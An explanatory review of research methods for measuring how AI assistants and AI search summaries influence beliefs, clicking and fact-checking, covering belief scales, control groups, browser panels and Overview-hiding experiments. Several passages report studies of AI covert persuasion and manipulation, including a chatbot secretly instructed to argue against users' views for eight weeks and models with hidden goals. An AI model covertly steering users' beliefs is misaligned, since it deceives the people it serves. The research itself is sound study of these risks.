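# How researchers measure the influence of AI assistants on what people believe

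## What it takes to show that an assistant changed a belief

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that people use for questions, advice and everyday tasks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk to one each week, including about politics. Search engines now also show AI-written answers above their links. Political scientists, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have started to measure how this affects beliefs (what a person holds to be true), attitudes (how far a person favours or opposes something) and the habit of checking what one reads. They borrow many of their tools from older research on campaign advertising, canvassing and misinformation. Each tool is fairly simple, but the tools measure different outcomes, and it is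 easy to mistake a result about one outcome for a result about another.

### Four separate quantities

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether vitamin C prevents colds. He may read the answer, skim it or close the window. He may also check it against another source, which is called verification. Afterwards, his belief about vitamin C may be the same as before. What the assistant says, what people see, whether they check it and what they believe afterwards are four separate quantities, and a researcher can measure any one of them without knowing the others. The assistant's text is usually the easiest to collect, but a researcher can't tell from it alone what people believe afterwards.

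Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulative cues predict belief change in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, they counted how often a model used any of eight cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and separately recorded whether people changed their minds. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict whether persuasion succeeded, so a transcript full of them is poor evidence that the model changed anyone's mind.

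Users may also never see the content that is meant to influence them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave a chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. After eight weeks, four in ten of these users had not seen it mentioned once. Anyone who checked only the chatbot's instructions would have counted them all as exposed, meaning that they had received the content under study. Users who do see the content may still not take it in. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* by Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), participants were wrong in 9.8% of trials about which side an AI answer had taken.

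Checking claims against other sources is the behavior that laboratory designs most easily remove. Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window because the charities in the policy task were invented, and a quick search would have revealed this. The precaution is sensible, but it means their results describe people who cannot look anything up. That matters because readers seem to be bad at spotting errors from the text alone. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with people's sense that the persuader had lied (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

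Researchers also can't measure a message's effect by asking people how persuasive it seems. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on this method to rate a model's political persuasiveness. They point out that earlier research on campaign messages rarely found that such ratings track real changes of attitude.

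### Turning a belief into a number

Most experiments measure belief with a slider. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studies whether conversations with an AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Participants first describe a theory they find convincing, which a model condenses into one statement. Participants then rate "your level of confidence that this statement is true" from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true), and rate the same statement again after the conversation. Both ratings therefore refer to exactly the claim under discussion. They are also noisy, since a person whose settled view is 70 may put the slider at 64 one day and 77 the next.

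Averaging several questions into an index reduces noise, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Velez and colleagues, for example, asked whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should have a guaranteed minimum to live on. An index is somewhat less focused than a single question, since the score of a person who comes to accept the principle but not the $1,500 moves only part of the way. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) combines the two approaches, with a slider for belief in the particular theory and, in its first three studies, a questionnaire on conspiracist thinking in general. Using both helps show whether people changed their minds only about that theory or changed their general outlook too.

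A rating holds two pieces of information, the side a person is on and how firmly. Wu and colleagues separate them. Their slider cannot rest on 50, so everyone takes a side. Subtract 50 from each rating and call the results x₁ (before the AI answer) and x₂ (after it). The sign gives the direction of the belief and the distance from zero gives its strength. Let a be +1 if the assistant supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Then:

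- a belief switch occurs when x₁ × x₂ is negative, meaning the person has crossed the midpoint;
- the belief shift is a × (x₂ − x₁), which is positive when the person moves towards the assistant's side.

Ana, an invented person, gives 70 to the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Her x₁ is +20. What happens next could fall into any of five categories.

| Assistant's position | Ana's second rating | Switch? | Shift | Category |
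|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 35 | Yes | +35 | Flip |
| Claim is false | 58 | No | +12 | Weakening |
| Claim is true | 85 | No | +15 | Reinforcement |
| Either | 70 | No | 0 | Unchanged |
| Claim is false | 80 | No | −10 | Deviation |

In Wu and colleagues' study of 304 participants, 21.0% of trials ended in a flip, 28.7% in reinforcement, 9.0% in weakening, 22.1% in no change and 19.3% in deviation. A yes-or-no measure would have missed the 37.7% of trials in which people moved towards the assistant without crossing the midpoint. Deviation fell to 12.2% when the researchers re-sorted the trials by the side participants thought the assistant had taken, so some of it came from participants misreading the assistant's position.

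The choice between direction and strength can decide the answer to a research question. Does a confident tone persuade? In this experiment confidently worded answers shifted ratings further than hedged ones did, by 13.2 points against 10.6, but they did not produce significantly more switches. By strength the answer is yes, and by direction it is no. (Plain wording, neither hedged nor emphatic, beat hedging on both.)

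Change scores also depend heavily on people's starting beliefs, so the same AI can appear to have a weak or strong influence depending on whom a study recruits. For *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of ratings from people judging whether a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI gave its opinion. They paid bonuses under a rule that rewards honest probabilities, which is possible only where a true answer exists. When the AI said "over 21", people who had put the chance at 90% or more moved by less than one point on average, while those who had put it at 10% or less moved by 29 points.

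### Why before-and-after ratings need a comparison group

People's ratings of a belief can change after a conversation for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant, so a fall from 80 to 66 does not by itself show persuasion. Participants may notice gaps in their reasons for a belief when they write them out, and some give the answers they think the researchers want.

A less obvious cause is regression to the mean. Costello and colleagues keep only people who rate their belief in their conspiracy theory at 50 or above. A woman whose settled view is 48 might happen to answer 55, while a man whose settled view is 52 might happen to answer 46. She would enter the study and he would not. Her second rating will probably be closer to 48, and with enough people like her, the average falls even if the assistant changes no one's mind.

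To isolate the effect of an assistant's arguments, researchers can add a control group that does everything the first group does except encounter those arguments. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues had some participants discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with the AI, while others chatted with it about cats and dogs, firefighters or the medical system. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the first group and by 1.4 in the second, so the estimated effect of the arguments is about 13 points. The correction was small, but the researchers needed the control group to measure it.

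Wu and colleagues had no comparison group without an AI answer, since every trial showed one. Some of the flips in their 21.0% figure may be second thoughts that people would have had anyway. Their comparison of hedged and confident tones is more reliable, because such second thoughts would affect both equally.

The meaning of a measured effect depends on what the comparison group does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) uses the standard definition, which is the average opinion of the treated group after the conversation minus the average opinion of a group that had no persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues set a harder test by giving their comparison group information cards that also favoured one side. A null result would therefore mean that the assistant had no more influence than the cards, not that it had no influence. On food supplements, a model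 with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate strengthened existing beliefs less often than the cards did.

### Random assignment and the size of an effect

A comparison group helps only if it resembles the treated group. People who choose to consult an assistant about politics may differ from those who don't in age, education, curiosity and other traits that questionnaires miss. Random assignment avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets which treatment. In a large enough sample, the groups then match on average in every respect, measured or not, so researchers can attribute a later difference in beliefs to the treatment if it is larger than chance would produce.

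That protection weakens when more people drop out of one group than the other. In the experiment just described, 5.1% of those who began the conspiracy dialogue left before the second rating, versus 2.4% in the comparison group. If the AI had failed to persuade the people who left, the measured effect would be too large. Costello and colleagues recalculated the effect assuming that no one who left had changed their belief, and got 12.5 points.

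Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary between people. If four people answer 40, 40, 60 and 60, the average is 50 and everyone is 10 points from it, so one SD is 10 points. A treatment that moves the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.5 SD. Velez and colleagues measured attitudes on a five-point scale. The effect was 0.36 SD (0.49 points) for one openly persuasive conversation and 0.034 SD (0.05 points) for eight weeks with the covertly persuasive chatbot.

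An effect expressed in standard deviations depends on how much participants' starting ratings vary. Costello and colleagues' 13-point change equals 0.88 SD partly because they admitted only people whose starting ratings were in the upper half of the scale, which kept the standard deviation to about 15 points. In a group with a standard deviation of 30 points, the same change would be 0.43 SD. Percentage points can also measure different things. Hackenburg and colleagues use them for points on a 0–100 scale of agreement. When Chen and colleagues report that a conversation raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, they mean the share of people who supported it.

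Some people assigned to a treatment never receive it. The intent-to-treat effect includes them, because it is the average difference between everyone assigned to the treatment and everyone assigned to the comparison group, whether or not exposure took place. Suppose ten people are assigned a persuasive chatbot. Six meet its arguments and move by 5 points each, while the other four never meet them and do not move. The intent-to-treat effect is the average over all ten, 3 points. Dropping the four would undo the random assignment, because the six who met the arguments probably talk to the chatbot more, or about different things, and nobody can identify their counterparts in the comparison group. Dividing 3 by the 60% exposed gives 5 points, the complier effect, but only under assumptions that need their own defence. Velez and colleagues' 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect.

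### From an experiment to a population

A laboratory effect is an answer to the question of what happens once a conversation takes place. Chen and colleagues take from the political scientist John Zaller the point that persuasion has two steps, since a person must first receive a message and only then can accept it. With a term added for forgetting, the average lasting change across a population is:

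share of people exposed × average effect on the exposed × share of the effect that lasts

In an invented example, 4% of a country's adults have a conversation in which an assistant argues for a new tax. The conversation moves their views by an average of 10 points on a 0–100 scale, and 30% of that change remains after six months. The average lasting change across all adults is then 0.04 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.12 points. This would rise to 0.24 points if the assistant were twice as persuasive, or to 1.2 points if it were equally persuasive but 40% of adults had the conversation.

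Exposure is the term that can vary the most. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on online content in general, argues that widely seen material often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical material, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Exposure to a chatbot can be very low. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people a dollar to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, at most 73 (under 1%) typed two or more messages.

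Few studies have estimated how much of the effect lasts, and their estimates differ widely. Chen and colleagues measured an effect of 0.363 points on a five-point scale straight after the conversation and 0.206 five weeks later, so more than half remained. Hackenburg and colleagues retested their participants after five to ten months and found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The two studies differed in issues and models as well as in delay, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly the effect fades.

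The multiplication also rests on assumptions that may be wrong. It assumes that people exposed in ordinary life are as easy to persuade as paid participants, whereas Velez and colleagues expect that those who bring up politics with a chatbot are the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. It also counts only one exposure, although *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers on partisan media have generally assumed that the effects of repeated exposures add up even as each one fades. And because opposite changes cancel in an average, the result could be zero even if an assistant had changed every user's mind, half in one direction and half in the other.

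No single method covers every term. In the table below, "yes" means that the method normally records the term as it happens, without relying on memory. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so for belief "yes" means that the method asks people what they believe at the time.

| Method | What the assistant says | What people see | Whether they check | What they believe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
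| Browser panels | Only if the software saves page text | Pages opened, not what they read | Yes, on the recorded device | Only with an added survey |
| Experiments on search pages | Yes | Yes, as shown on the page | Yes, through clicks | Only with an added survey |
| Laboratory studies of checking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single-conversation persuasion experiments | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
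| Field experiments lasting weeks | Yes, on the study's own platform | Yes, on that platform | Rarely | Yes, repeatedly |
| Conversation logs | Yes | Text delivered, not what they read | Only inside the chat | No |
| Surveys and interviews | From memory | From memory | From memory | Yes |

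## Browser panels: what people do after seeing an AI answer

A browser panel is a group of people who agree to let software on their devices record which web pages they visit. Researchers use panels because people report their own internet use inaccurately, and their reports of AI use may be especially inaccurate. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) notes that survey respondents may understate their AI use because they expect disapproval. Panel records can also cover the months before someone first tried an AI assistant, which lets researchers compare that person's browsing before and after.

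### How a panel works

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, bought the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults from a panel that the survey company Ipsos runs. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025), in *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Ipsos picks home addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery list and recruits residents to a general survey panel.
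2. Panel members who are willing to share their browsing accept a privacy policy and install an app on at least one phone, tablet or computer.
3. The app logs the address of each page they open in a web browser, with the time, the device and the length of the visit. The address of a Google results page contains the search terms, so the log also reveals what people searched for.
4. The log holds addresses and not the pages themselves. To find out what a page showed, the researchers have software load the address again and save the text (scraping).

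Pew's sample shrank from 1,254 people to 900. The original 1,254 were members of the tracked panel who had answered a survey in November 2023. By March 2025, 1,102 of them were still active members, 992 had agreed to let Ipsos pass on their individual records, and 900 used a tracked device that month. Pew then weighted the data so that people from under-represented groups counted for more.

### What Pew found

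The 900 panelists made 2,457,176 page visits in March. Of these, 91,121 were to Google search pages, covering 68,879 different searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that 12,593 of the searches (18%) produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows on many result pages. Overviews appeared for 8% of searches with one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more.

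In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) compared the next address in each person's log with the links on the search page to see what the person did next. They counted a match with a search result, or with one of the first three sources cited in the AI Overview, as a click. They counted another Google search as continuing to search, and any other address as leaving for a different site. They treated the session as over if the person exited the browser for five seconds or more.

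| Next action | Visits with an Overview | Visits without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again, or left for a page not listed | about 65% | about 69% |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the others from 100%.)

The 1% figure is based on very few clicks. If 18% of the 91,121 visits showed an Overview, about 16,400 did, and 1% of those is about 160 clicks. Because the published figure is rounded, the number could be anywhere from about 80 to 250. About 58% of the panelists, or around 520 people, saw at least one Overview during the month, so most of them can't have clicked on a cited source even once. The data show that such clicks were rare, but there were too few to compare, say, health searches with shopping searches.

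The coding rules also affect this number, in both directions. Most Overviews cited at least three sources and some cited more, but a click on the fourth would count as leaving for a different site. A click on a link that appeared both in the Overview and among the ordinary results counted as a click on the Overview.

### What the statistical model adjusts for

Google doesn't show Overviews at random. They appear more often for questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not click on anything, with or without an Overview. People also differ in how often they click on results.

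Chapekis and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a mixed-effects logistic regression. It predicts the odds of a click, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

log odds of a click = baseline + Overview + question + noun and verb + number of words + interactions + person

The terms from "Overview" to "interactions" are fixed effects, which are the same for every panelist. The interactions let the association with an Overview vary by type of search. The last term is a random effect, which gives each panelist a personal baseline. In practice, the model compares visits by panelists with similar clicking habits who typed searches of a similar form. A second model does the same for whether the panelist ended the session.

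Panelists' baseline click rates vary widely. For a plain two-word search with no Overview, the coefficients imply that a typical panelist clicks on a result about 6% of the time, compared with about 25% for someone one standard deviation above the typical panelist and about 1% for someone one standard deviation below. An Overview lowers the typical panelist's rate to about 3%, so click rates depend more on who is searching than on whether an Overview appears.

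The differences between visits with and without an Overview remained statistically significant after these adjustments, but their size depends on the search. For a plain two-word search, an Overview is associated with 47% lower odds of a click. For a ten-word question containing a noun and a verb, the same coefficients give 21% lower odds, though some of the interaction terms used to calculate the second figure are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Long questions tend to trigger Overviews, so the association may be weakest in the searches where people see Overviews most often.

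The model does not account for what the person wanted to know or what else was on the page, so Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. Only experiments that hide Overviews at random can establish whether Overviews change what people do.

### A lesson from featured snippets

An older panel study, *Google the Gatekeeper* (Gleason, Hu and colleagues, 2023), gives some idea of how misleading raw differences in clicks can be. It examined how featured snippets and similar boxes changed clicking. Featured snippets, which Google has shown since 2014, are passages copied from a web page and placed above the results. From April to December 2020, participants used a browser extension (software added to a browser) that saved each Google results page as it appeared on the screen. The cleaned data contained 477,485 pages from 1,756 people.

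The researchers looked for pairs of searches with nearly the same meaning, where one had produced a snippet at the top of the page and the other an ordinary link. They measured similarity with a language model and read samples of the pairs to check that they were comparable. Then they adjusted for remaining differences in topic, in the other boxes on the page, and in what the person had done on the previous search.

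People clicked 10 percentage points less often on pages with a featured snippet before matching, and 6.5 points less often after matching and adjustment. For direct answers, such as dictionary definitions and sports results, the difference fell from 37 points to 12.1. Knowledge panels, the fact boxes at the side of the page, seemed to cut clicks by 12 points before matching, but their adjusted effect was indistinguishable from zero.

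The Pew model adjusts for the form of a search but not for its meaning, so some of the gap between 8% and 15% could disappear in the same way, though it is hard to say how much. Gleason and colleagues' estimate is also limited because it comes from 3,330 matched pairs and covers only searches that had a close match.

### Search pages collected weeks later

Gleason and colleagues had a copy of what each participant saw, but the Pew researchers had only the addresses, so they ran the searches again on 10 and 11 April, between 10 and 41 days after the visits. Pew Research Center gives the collection dates as 7 to 17 April. By then, an Overview may have appeared or disappeared, and the links may have changed. If a result someone clicked was no longer listed, it would look as if they had left for an unrelated site.

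Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, provide data for judging both errors. Over 40 days they ran trending Google searches, many of them more than once. In 17,867 pairs of consecutive runs on different days, the two runs agreed 96% of the time on whether an Overview appeared. That figure overstates how consistently Overviews appear, because most searches had no Overview in either run. About 4 pairs in 100 disagreed, and only about 14 searches in 100 produced an Overview, so roughly one Overview in seven would have been absent from the other run. If such errors are random, they make visits with and without Overviews look more alike, and the real difference in clicks would be larger than the measured one.

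The links are much less stable. When both runs produced an Overview, the two cited exactly the same pages in only 0.24% of cases, and their average overlap was 0.157. Overlap is the number of links that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct links across the two. Two lists of eight links that share two have an overlap of 2/14, or 0.14. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which probably change faster than ordinary ones, and collected them a year after Pew. Even so, Pew's 1% is probably too low, because it depends on matching clicks from March with source lists from April.

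The same may be true of the 8% and the 15%. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that ordinary Google results for the same searches overlapped by only 45% on separate occasions. Gleason and colleagues, who had the original pages, found that people clicked on something 52.5% of the time. They had excluded searches that led straight to another search, but counting those as searches without a click would still leave a rate of around 40%. The studies differ in year, device and page design, so missed clicks may explain only part of the gap. The contrast between 8% and 15% is more trustworthy than either number alone, as long as links don't change faster on pages with Overviews.

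Scraping sooner would help only a little. *Beyond time delays*, by Ulloa, Mangold and colleagues, compared news pages saved inside German participants' browsers with pages scraped from the same addresses by a server. Even with almost no delay, scraping missed at least 33.8% of the content, and waiting 90 days added only about 6.5 percentage points to the discrepancy. A server has no subscriptions or logins, so it often receives a different page. It can also receive text that no user sees. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found that some result pages on 8 and 9 April 2025 contained an Overview in their code that Google had hidden from view.

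### What changes when people start using an assistant

Panels that run for years can show how browsing changes around the time a person starts using an AI assistant. Comscore, a company that measures web audiences, gives US households incentives to share their browsing. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used its records for 2019–2024 in *Beyond Search*. Many people try an assistant once and forget about it, so the researchers count someone as an adopter only if they visit an assistant in each of three consecutive weeks, and they date the adoption to the first of those weeks.

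This rule yielded 4,394 adopters between August 2023 and January 2024. For each calendar week, the researchers compared people who had already adopted with people who had not yet adopted, over the 12 weeks before and after adoption. They also adjusted for visits to email sites, a rough measure of time spent online.

The number of different websites that adopters visited each week jumped at adoption and stayed above its earlier level, although the increase faded. Searching rose briefly and then declined, with estimates too noisy to say where it ended up. Gholami and colleagues raise the possibility that something else caused both the adoption and the extra browsing. For example, someone who begins planning a move abroad may take up an assistant, search more and open many new sites in the same week. A jump in the very week of adoption fits this explanation well, so we can't conclude from these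 results that assistants make people explore.

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, applied the same three-week rule to Comscore data from 2022 and 2023 and found that searching fell by more than 20%. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the drop among Padilla and colleagues' 2,041 adopters appeared only about 20 weeks after adoption, and Gholami and colleagues followed adopters for only 12 weeks.

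In both studies, people chose when to adopt. A working paper from Bocconi University instead uses the dates when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to more users, as described in Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*. Households that gained access made 9.4% fewer traditional searches than similar households with no history of using ChatGPT or Claude, and 17% fewer after 20 weeks. When the researchers compared two groups of ChatGPT users who gained access at different times, the estimates fell to 4.9% and 8.2%. About half of the first estimate may therefore reflect differences between households that use ChatGPT and those that don't.

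Gholami and colleagues also asked whether assistants concentrate people's visits on fewer websites. They could not measure this with Comscore's data, so they used a second panel of 308 Chrome users, whose browser extension saved full pages. For the five minutes after each search or message to an assistant, they calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each website's share of visits. The index is 1 if all visits go to one site and 0.5 if they split evenly between two (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5).

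Among people who used assistants, the index was 0.639 after a message to an assistant and 0.644 after a search. Over the whole browsing session, the order reverses, with 0.634 for assistants and 0.630 for searches. *Beyond Search* says in places that assistants disperse people across a wider range of sites, but differences this small support only the weaker claim in its abstract, that traffic from assistants is no more concentrated than traffic from search.

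In sessions where people in this panel searched but used no assistant, they visited an average of 17.2 websites if an Overview appeared and 12.1 if none did. But the more searches a person makes, the more likely it is that at least one produces an Overview, and these sessions typically lasted almost two hours. Among assistant users, the difference was 2.6 sites after adjusting for the person and the length of the session, and 1.7 after also adjusting for the type of search. These results don't necessarily conflict with Pew's, which measured the next step after a single search. People could click less on a results page and still visit many sites during the session.

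### What a browsing log leaves out

Pew's data covers only web browsers, not phone apps, and it misses work computers and any other device without the tracking software. In March 2025, 13% of the panelists visited an AI tool's website. In an earlier Pew survey, a third of US adults said they had used a chatbot at some point. The two figures needn't agree, because the first covers only one month, but the log doesn't show how much of the difference is due to apps.

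Browser panels also usually lack the text of conversations. Comscore records that someone opened chatgpt.com, but not what they asked or what answer they got. The extension in Gholami and colleagues' smaller panel does capture conversations, but they recruited that panel mainly through Facebook advertisements and paid participants up to $245 each.

Browser panels record almost nothing about reading. Someone who studies an AI Overview carefully and then closes the browser produces the same record as someone who glances at it and gives up. Time on the page helps a little. Gleason and colleagues estimated that a featured snippet kept people there 3.7 seconds longer. But time on the page can't distinguish reading from a pause to answer the door, and researchers need other evidence to tell whether fewer clicks mean less checking.

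Panels also exclude everyone who refuses tracking. Weighting can correct for age or education but not for wariness, and people who are wary of tracking software may also be wary of AI answers. If so, panels contain too few of the people most likely to check those answers. People who do join can still disable the tracker, and in the YouGov panel behind *Exposed* (2025), 65 people had no recorded activity for a month.

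### Linking browsing to beliefs

None of these studies asked people what they believed about the things they had looked up. The obvious remedy is to survey the same panelists repeatedly. *Is tracking all that it takes?* did this for news in 2021, matching three rounds of survey answers to individual browsing records in Spain, Portugal and Italy. The paper points out that even counting visits to political articles requires choices, such as how long a visit must last, that can change the results.

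A German panel now has most of what a study of AI answers would need. *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes a browser extension that the social science institute GESIS has used with more than 1,000 people for over two years. The extension records clicks and scrolling and saves each page as the browser displays it, which avoids the problem of late scraping. GESIS also surveys the participants, so researchers can connect what people saw with their stated attitudes. On email sites, the extension records the name of the site and where people click and scroll, but not the full address or the content of the page. Participants can suspend recording for 15 minutes at a time. The saved pages could include conversations with AI assistants, unless GESIS restricts those sites. The paper does not report any results about AI and beliefs.

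The nearest equivalent for AI assistants is the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, who asked the same question about basic income in every weekly survey. They could compare the answers with a record of each person's chats, but only those on the study's own platform.

A linked panel would still face self-selection, because people often look up a topic when their views on it are already changing. It would also need many participants. The Pew panelists saw about 16,400 Overviews in a month, across all subjects. If one in a thousand had concerned vaccines (an invented figure), a survey about vaccines would have had only 16 exposures to study. Running a panel for years, as GESIS does, increases that number, but the AI products change during that time, so early and late exposures would be to different versions.

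## Experiments on AI summaries in search

Researchers have run two kinds of experiments in which people are randomly assigned to see an AI summary or not. In the first, they alter live search pages while people look up whatever they like, and then count clicks. These experiments have not measured what people believe about the topics they searched for. In the second, researchers show paid participants a mock search page, usually with nothing to click on, and then ask for their opinions.

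### Hiding Overviews with a browser extension

Google decides which searches produce an Overview, and outside researchers have no say in it. They can, however, change a page once it has reached someone's computer. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, built a Chrome extension that works roughly like this:

1. The participant searches on Google in the usual way.
2. The extension notes whether the page contains an Overview, and where on the page it is.
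3. For participants in the group without Overviews, the extension deletes the Overview and moves the other results up to fill the space.
4. The extension records clicks, scrolling and the pages that the participant visits next.

The altered page looks like an ordinary Google page without an Overview. In a survey afterwards, more than 95% of participants, with or without Overviews, had not noticed any change or were not sure.

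Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Candidates had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The study's browser extension then checked their last 20 days of browsing to exclude people who rarely searched or who used the computer mainly for surveys. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 took part. The researchers removed 19 people for working as search quality raters for Google.

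The researchers randomly assigned 396 participants to ordinary Google and 374 to Google without Overviews. For the other 295, the extension redirected every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The researchers collected two weeks of data from each person in January and February 2026.

Overviews appeared for about 41% of searches, and hiding them can only affect those searches. The extension records each Overview before deleting it, so the researchers can compare searches that triggered one across the two groups. This comparison would be biased if people without Overviews started typing different searches, but in the April draft the share of searches that triggered an Overview was nearly the same, at 43% with Overviews visible and 41% with them hidden.

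The remaining searches, for which Google offered no Overview, provide a check on the method. Both groups saw the same kind of page and clicked at about the same rate (0.63 and 0.66 times per search). If one group had simply been more inclined to click, the rates would have differed here too.

### Fewer clicks, unchanged satisfaction

The June 2026 revision of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that participants made 0.37 organic clicks per search when an Overview appeared and 0.62 when the extension hid it, a 39.8% fall. Organic clicks are clicks on unpaid links to outside websites. Zero-click searches, which end without an organic click, made up 73% of searches with Overviews and 54% without, a reported rise of 34.5%. The April draft reported 0.38 clicks per search with Overviews and 0.61 without, a 38% fall, and zero-click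 shares of 72% and 54%.

These percentages apply only to searches that produce an Overview. Across all searches, the April draft reports 0.64 clicks per search with Overviews hidden and 0.52 with ordinary Google, a fall of about 19%. The count of organic clicks covers links anywhere on the page, so it already includes clicks on the Overviews' own sources, which Agarwal and Sen put at about 8% of all clicks.

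In the experiment, 27% of searches with an Overview led to a click, compared with 46% of those without one. Chapekis and colleagues found a similar proportional gap in their panel data, but much lower click rates. The difference in rates fits the suspicion that the panel study missed many clicks, although paid Prolific users may also click more than other people.

Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page. Removing one from there raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while removing one from lower down made no difference (0.68 and 0.69). Google chooses the position and may put an Overview at the top when the Overview can answer the question completely, so only an experiment that varied the position at random could show whether moving Overviews down would restore the clicks.

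The effect also varied with the purpose of the search. Hiding the Overview added 0.26 clicks per informational search, and these searches made up 71% of the sample. The researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero for searches meant to reach a particular site or buy something, but the sample had far fewer of these. In the April draft, people who were comfortable with AI tools made 0.28 more clicks per search when Overviews were hidden, while less comfortable people made 0.15 more. The difference between people with more and less trust in AI was not statistically significant.

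Agarwal and Sen found no clear evidence that Overviews make up for the lost clicks by encouraging people to search more, but their estimate is imprecise. Participants with ordinary Google made about 98 searches in two weeks. Hiding Overviews reduced this by an estimated 5 searches, with a 95% interval from about 22 fewer to 12 more.

At the end, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews reduce visits to websites without measurably improving the search experience. The ratings don't establish that Overviews are useless to the people who read them.

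The survey asked about Google in general, and most participants had not noticed that anything was missing, so their answers may have reflected years of past use. Asking people right after individual searches would be a more sensitive test. The survey also did not check whether people had found the right answer, and people can be satisfied with a wrong one.

Participants with and without Overviews spent similar amounts of time on the sites they opened, and were about equally likely to leave within ten seconds or go back to the results. This suggests that Overviews did not mainly prevent hasty, pointless visits, since the group without Overviews would then have had more of them.

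The experiment provides little evidence about what people believe. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the study's advance registration, lists clicks, scrolling and time on pages as the main outcomes, plus a survey about the search experience. The closest measure of belief is trust in AI-generated information, which was about the same in both groups after two weeks. The extension works only in Chrome on a computer, so the results exclude phone searches.

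*AI Overviews in Academic Search* reports a small experiment on a search engine for research literature, in which AI summaries made no significant difference to clicks.

*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) had only 30 participants, though, and they rarely expanded the summaries beyond the first four lines shown by default. A study that small could easily fail to detect a drop as large as the one Agarwal and Sen measured.

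### Why the AI Mode results are tentative

The AI Mode group clicked least, at 0.36 times per search across all searches, compared with 0.53 for ordinary Google. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but they became less alike as many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or added another one that forces Google back to a plain list of links. Those who stayed may have been people who seldom click on links anyway. An intent-to-treat analysis would normally deal with this, but people who uninstall the extension stop producing data.

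Agarwal and Sen also count a whole AI Mode conversation as a single search, even if the person asks several questions. This inflates clicks per search and so makes the gap look smaller, while the departure of people who like links probably makes it look larger. There is no good way to tell which distortion is bigger.

The low satisfaction in this group is easier to believe, because the people who disliked AI Mode most had probably already left, and those who stayed still rated Google more than a point lower (out of 5) than the group with ordinary Google did. But participants had to use AI Mode for every search, including searches for a website they already knew. People who choose it for a complicated question may like it much better.

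### AI answers on a newspaper's website

A company that runs its own search engine can randomize what appears on the page without a browser extension. The Washington Post did this before launching its AI search feature, and *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the records. They cover 37,561 readers who searched the site between 1 October and 7 November 2024. Of these, 26,639 saw an ordinary list of articles, and the other 10,922 saw the list below an AI answer that cited up to five Post articles.

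Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often. Articles opened per reader therefore rose by 6% (0.82 × 1.29 ≈ 1.06), with a 95% interval of 1.7% to 10.1%.

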